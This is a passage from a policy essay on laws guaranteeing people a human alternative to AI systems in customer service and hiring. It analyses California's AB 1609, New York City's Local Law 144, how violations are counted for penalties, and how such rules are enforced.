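Yet the difference between those rates was also statistically significant. Both findings can be true, because a significance test checks for any difference, while the rule only flags large ones. An applicant who declines the AI system may not consider losing a tenth of their chances small. The 20% penalty in the hiring example would also pass, since it gives a ratio of exactly 0.80.

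The rule is even more lenient in customer service. If the AI route resolves 80% of cases, the human route could resolve only 64% and still pass. A bank should use a margin in percentage points instead.

With small numbers, the ratio can look alarming just by chance. Suppose 44 of the warehouse's 200 applicants choose a human interviewer, and one of them gets one of the ten jobs. The ratio is 0.39, less than half of what the rule requires. But if the route made no difference, the 44 would still get one job or none about three times in ten. The warehouse can't learn much from ten offers, but it could learn more by having new raters score all 200 transcripts without knowing which interviewer each applicant chose.

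## Enforcing equal treatment

The bank customer asked for a person, and 16 minutes later Dana Ruiz called her and refunded her $240. The bank would have broken a strict 15-minute limit, but it would have complied if it had connected her after two minutes to someone who could only read the chatbot's menu aloud. A rule about human alternatives has to use a measure an inspector can check, and measures that are easy to check may have little to do with whether the customer got help.

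### Four kinds of rule

A time limit is the simplest rule to enforce, because two timestamps are enough to show a breach. But a firm can meet it by hiring greeters who answer quickly and have no authority to decide anything. California's AB 1609 probably allows this, since it defines customer service agents by the work they do and sets no minimum authority. After the greeter answers, the customer can spend up to an hour in further queues (75 minutes in all if her first wait doesn't count towards the hour), and the last person she reaches may have no more power than the first. A better limit would run from her first request until she reaches someone who can settle the case. The regulator would then have to define what that person must be able to do, such as refund up to $300.

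A ban on obstructive design covers hidden buttons, repeated offers and menus that loop back to the start. A single screen recording can prove a breach without statistical evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission took this approach to subscriptions when it accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. Such a ban does not cover staffing, so a firm can comply by putting a large "Talk to a person" button on every screen while employing almost nobody to answer.

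A duty to reach equivalent outcomes comes closest to what people who decline an AI system want, but a breach is very hard to prove. In the bank's test with 800 customers, staff resolved 78% of cases and the AI route resolved 80%. A regulator who had to prove that the human route was worse would lose, because the gap could easily be chance. The bank would also lose if it had to prove the routes equivalent within five points. Whoever drafts the rule decides many cases in advance by choosing who has to prove what. A firm can also reach equivalence by letting its AI route get worse, so the duty needs a minimum standard for both routes.

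Anyone can check whether a firm has met a duty to publish figures. But the firm can still choose an average waiting time that counts every callback as zero, so the regulator has to define each figure. Figures that show poor service change nothing unless somebody acts on them, as MPs and journalists did with the British tax authority's waiting times.

No single rule covers the whole human route. A sensible minimum would ban obstruction, set a time limit that firms can meet only by providing a person with authority, and use published figures to decide which firms to inspect.

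### The argument over California's time limits

Business groups opposed AB 1609 mainly because of its time limits. In a May letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a coalition argued that staff working under time limits would make mistakes and let fraudsters through. Checking a caller's identity and legal authority takes time, as do calls with a new employee or across a language barrier. In a June letter, the Chamber added that companies need to handle emergencies and fraud before routine questions, and that fixed limits might force them to staff for peak demand all the time. Manufacturers made a similar point about product faults, which can cause a surge of technical calls.

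AB 1609 limits how long a customer waits, including time on hold during an identity check, but an employee can talk to the customer for as long as she likes. The fraud objection would be strong if the law also limited the length of the call. The objection about peaks is right about the cost, because a team large enough to answer within 15 minutes on the busiest Monday will have idle time on Wednesday. But the law lets a company offer an appointment within one business day, so it can move routine calls out of the peak and take urgent ones first.

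The coalition also wrote that businesses have no incentive to make people wait longer than necessary, but HP had done so on purpose the year before to push callers towards its website.

Reason Foundation criticized the March version for a different reason, which is still relevant to the final law. The bill did not require companies to log or report response times, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated breaches from customers' complaints alone. The foundation proposed judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or a machine. That standard would reward good service, and it would catch companies whose human agents greet customers but can't decide anything. But a company with an excellent chatbot could meet it without human agents, so it would not protect a person who declines AI.

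In *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered some of the objections by pointing out that the bill does not ban chatbots and sets only minimum requirements, for very large companies. They also quoted Internet Works, a trade group, which warned that offering a chatbot to a few users could require a company to provide human support to everyone, including users of free services. By then, the bill's exclusion for services with a free option was more than two months old.

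According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), requiring only a "good faith effort" significantly reduced the burden on business. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), however, called some of the bill's language vague and possibly difficult to enforce, and suggested defining "good faith". The legislature defined it in June, using the lenient test of "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that the coalition had asked for. The bill kept an added condition that a company must have "designed and intended" its standards to achieve compliance, despite the coalition's objection that courts would have to examine motives.

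Besides the longer limits, opponents won an exemption for business-to-business lines, explicit exceptions for power shut-offs and outages, and the use of account addresses to decide who counts as a Californian.

Other late changes weakened the law. On 25 June the bill still required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person, but the final text in GovBuddy requires only a "simple" one. A company could argue that a spoken command satisfies this even if it never tells callers that the command exists. The final law also omits the March version's complaint process and has no duty to keep records.

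The legislature rejected the coalition's request to let companies try the chatbot first. It also refused to give them a chance to correct a violation before paying a penalty.

### What happened under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented test of a rule that depends on publication and complaints. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants, though it does not guarantee applicants a human alternative. Anyone can look for an audit on an employer's website, so compliance should be easy to check.

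For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began, and found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. They found no audit for 95% of the employers, but the study could not determine how many were breaking the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool at all, or might have decided that the law does not cover its tool because staff give the score less weight than something else. It might also have sent its notices by email, where the students would not have seen them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption.

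Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The city set no maximum racial gap, so an employer could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing an audit that showed a large one. But that audit could help someone bring a discrimination case under another law, which could cost the employer far more than a Local Law 144 penalty. A rule on human alternatives could create the same problem if reporting long waits exposed a company to lawsuits that it could avoid by reporting nothing.

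Even an accurate audit may not show what an applicant needs to know. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers and does not distinguish overall results from results for individual positions. Their study found that pooled figures can hide a gap in particular jobs. Published waiting times for the human alternative could mislead in the same way if a bank combined its card team's figures with those of a quieter department.

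The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. *Null Compliance* (2024) reported no known complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The shortage of complaints is therefore not evidence that applicants were satisfied.

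The department had also reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Some of the 17 might prove lawful, but a few borderline cases would not explain a difference this large.

The Comptroller blamed the department for being passive. *Null Compliance* puts more of the blame on the law, which gave the department no specific power to look for violations and let each employer decide whether it was covered. Both explanations are probably right, because better call routing would not have told an applicant that a hidden tool had scored her, and a stronger law would have achieved little if complaints were still misrouted.

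The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. A bill introduced on 12 November would let the department challenge unconscionable practices without first writing a rule about them. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

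The analytics division helped recover $131.5 million for DoorDash's delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Employers have to keep pay records, which analysts can search for underpayments that nobody reported. The same analysts could search for people who asked for a human and never reached one, but only if companies had to record those requests.

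### Cases about a missing or inferior human route

Regulators and courts have used older laws to act against organizations that gave people inadequate ways to reach a person, usually because some other duty was involved. In July 2022, two federal regulators fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. The bank had used an automated fraud filter in place of reasonable investigations, frozen people's accounts and given them little recourse when there was no fraud. The law in the case requires banks to investigate reported errors. It creates no general right to talk to a person, but a bank that cannot investigate properly with software has to use people.

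Data protection law has dealt more directly with the lack of access to a human. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software rated riders and influenced who got work. Among other failings, the company gave riders no adequate procedure to obtain human intervention or contest the results. In 2024 the authority fined it another €5 million, partly over similar failings, which suggests the first fine had not been enough. Both cases concerned human review of automated decisions, not the option to decline automated handling beforehand.

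A disability case in California shows how a court can compare an automated route with a human one. Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's in 2016 because he could not order through its website. The company argued that he could telephone instead, but he had called twice and hung up each time after more than 45 minutes on hold. In 2021 a federal judge refused to accept the phone line as a substitute, and Robles was awarded $4,000. He wanted the automated route and found the human one too slow, but the same reasoning, that a company can't rely on an alternative that hardly works, applies equally to someone who can't use a chatbot.

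### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose a company ignores 100,000 requests for a person in a year and saves $5 on each, or $500,000 in total. If a court imposes $10,000 per violation, the company loses money once the court penalises more than 50 violations, or one in every 2,000 requests. AB 1609's lower maximum of $5,000 for the first violation does not change this threshold, because 50 violations would cost up to $495,000 and 51 up to $505,000.

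On those figures the penalty looks severe. But the company also has to consider whether anyone will bring a case at all. Breaking the rule stops paying when

*chance of a penalty* × *violations counted* × *penalty for each* > *requests ignored* × *saving on each*

If the company expects a one-in-ten chance of a successful case, a court would have to count more than 500 violations to remove the profit. How the court counts then matters more than the size of the penalty. AB 1609 does not define a violation, and at least three readings are possible:

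| One violation is | Violations in a year | Maximum penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's practice as a whole | 1 | $5,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Each working day on which it ignores requests | 250 | $2,495,000 | 20% |
| Each request it ignores | 100,000 | About $1 billion | 0.05% |

A court is unlikely to impose a billion-dollar penalty for unanswered calls, and it doesn't have to, because the amounts in the law are maximums. At $500 a request, the penalty would total $50 million, and a 1% chance of having to pay it would remove the profit.

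The coalition asked the legislature to rule out counting violations by customer, interaction or call. The legislature did not, which gives prosecutors an argument for counting each request, although courts are often wary of reading much into a failed amendment. A company could reply that its good faith depends on its general standards, so one bad set of standards is one violation. Courts have chosen low counts before, as when the judge in the Domino's case treated Robles's difficulties as a single violation.

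Local Law 144 has the same gap. Its penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but *Null Compliance* notes that the law does not specify whether violations are counted by hiring tool, applicant or job posting. The study's theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year assumes one violation a day at the top rate. A large employer might rather pay that than publish an audit that helped someone sue it for discrimination.

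Businesses fairly complain about the opposite extreme, in which one employee's mistake costs $10,000. AB 1609 already deals with much of this, since a company with reasonable standards has made a good faith effort even if someone occasionally waits too long. The coalition wanted more protection, with a first penalty of $2,500 that a company would pay only if it failed to correct the problem after a warning. Under that rule, the company that ignored 100,000 requests could wait for the warning, fix its phone line and keep the $500,000.

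A legislature can avoid much of the argument by counting each request a company fails to meet as a separate violation and setting a modest fine for each. It can also base the fine on the company's size. For breaches of people's rights, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For a company at AB 1609's $500 million threshold, either limit would be about $20 million. In the example, compliance would be cheaper for a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught only if it expected a fine of more than $5 million.

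### The records an inspector needs

A prosecutor who relies on complaints to show 51 violations needs 51 people who complained, kept evidence and can say when they asked for a human. If one ignored customer in 1,000 complains and half of those have a screenshot, 100,000 ignored requests produce 50 usable cases. With a proper log, the company could list all the recognised requests in a few minutes.

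For each person who asks for a human, the log should contain:

- the time and channel of the first request, and the words, button or key that made it
- every later request, offer of automated help, transfer and callback
- the time an employee joined, with that employee's ID
- what the employee could decide, such as a refund limit
- the outcome, and whether the person came back with the same problem within a week
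- for anyone who never reached an employee, when and how the contact ended

For the bank customer, these entries would show her request, her 16-minute wait, Dana's $300 limit and the $240 refund. An inspector could see that the bank was a minute late but solved the problem.

The entry for authority is the easiest to fake. A company can record a $300 refund limit for every greeter and tell them never to use it. The inspector should compare the recorded limits with the decisions greeters make. If 40 employees are listed as able to approve refunds and they approve none in a month, they probably lack that authority in practice.

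The log leaves out requests that the software missed, so the company should also keep a sample of complete conversations, and the inspector should choose which ones to read. To compare outcomes, the inspector needs similar records for people who stayed with the AI system.

Keeping these records creates a privacy risk. The company should hide the log and any other record of refusals from employees who decide cases. It can delete most transcripts once the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

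A company that keeps records creates evidence against itself, so a law that leaves record-keeping voluntary rewards companies that keep none. The simplest remedy is for the regulator to presume that a request went unmet if the customer can show that she asked for a person and the company can't produce a record of what happened next. AB 1609 has no such presumption.

### Who should enforce the rule

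Public prosecutors can demand a company's records and deal with thousands of small losses in one case, but they can also decide that other work is more important. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) estimated that enforcement staff would cost California's justice department at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The department would probably spend nothing if it brought no cases. The same analysis mentions a forecast state deficit of around $35 billion a year, which may discourage the department from enforcing the law.

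Private lawsuits don't depend on a prosecutor's priorities, but the bank customer would be unwise to hire a lawyer over $240. Private enforcement works for small losses only if the law sets a minimum payment or lets many customers sue together, and American companies often use arbitration clauses to prevent group claims. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary defended leaving enforcement of AB 1609 to public prosecutors as a way to spare businesses unnecessary lawsuits, since the bill's standards could be confusing. That concern is reasonable, but clearer standards would also have addressed it.

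Californians may still try to sue under the state's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money sue over some violations of other statutes, even ones that give them no right to sue directly. A company would argue that AB 1609 rules this out, and a customer could recover only what she had lost, so few people are likely to sue on their own.

An ombudsman is much better suited to a single dispute. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service considers complaints about banks at no cost to the customer, and its final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. It can look at whether the bank treated her fairly without first deciding how to count violations. But the bank normally gets several weeks to answer the complaint first, which is too slow for someone whose only card is frozen. An ombudsman also hears only from people persistent enough to complain, and it exists to put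 individual cases right. A company may therefore find it cheaper to compensate those people than to hire staff.

Routine covert testing finds failures that nobody has reported. If a company ignores one request in ten, 30 independent test contacts have about a 96% chance of catching at least one failure. If it ignores one in 100, the chance is 26%, so finding no failures in 30 tests is weak evidence of good service.

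Test contacts may make poor evidence in court. AB 1609 protects customers with a California account address who need help with goods or services, and a company could argue that an official with an invented problem is not such a customer. The state could recruit real customers with real questions. It could also use the tests only to choose which companies' records to inspect, which avoids the argument and costs much less than inspecting every company's records.

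California could start by testing a few dozen large companies each quarter and demanding records from those that do worst. Prosecutors would bring cases over repeated failures, and an ombudsman could settle individual disputes in the meantime. The state should also test its own complaint line, as the Comptroller's auditors did in New York City.
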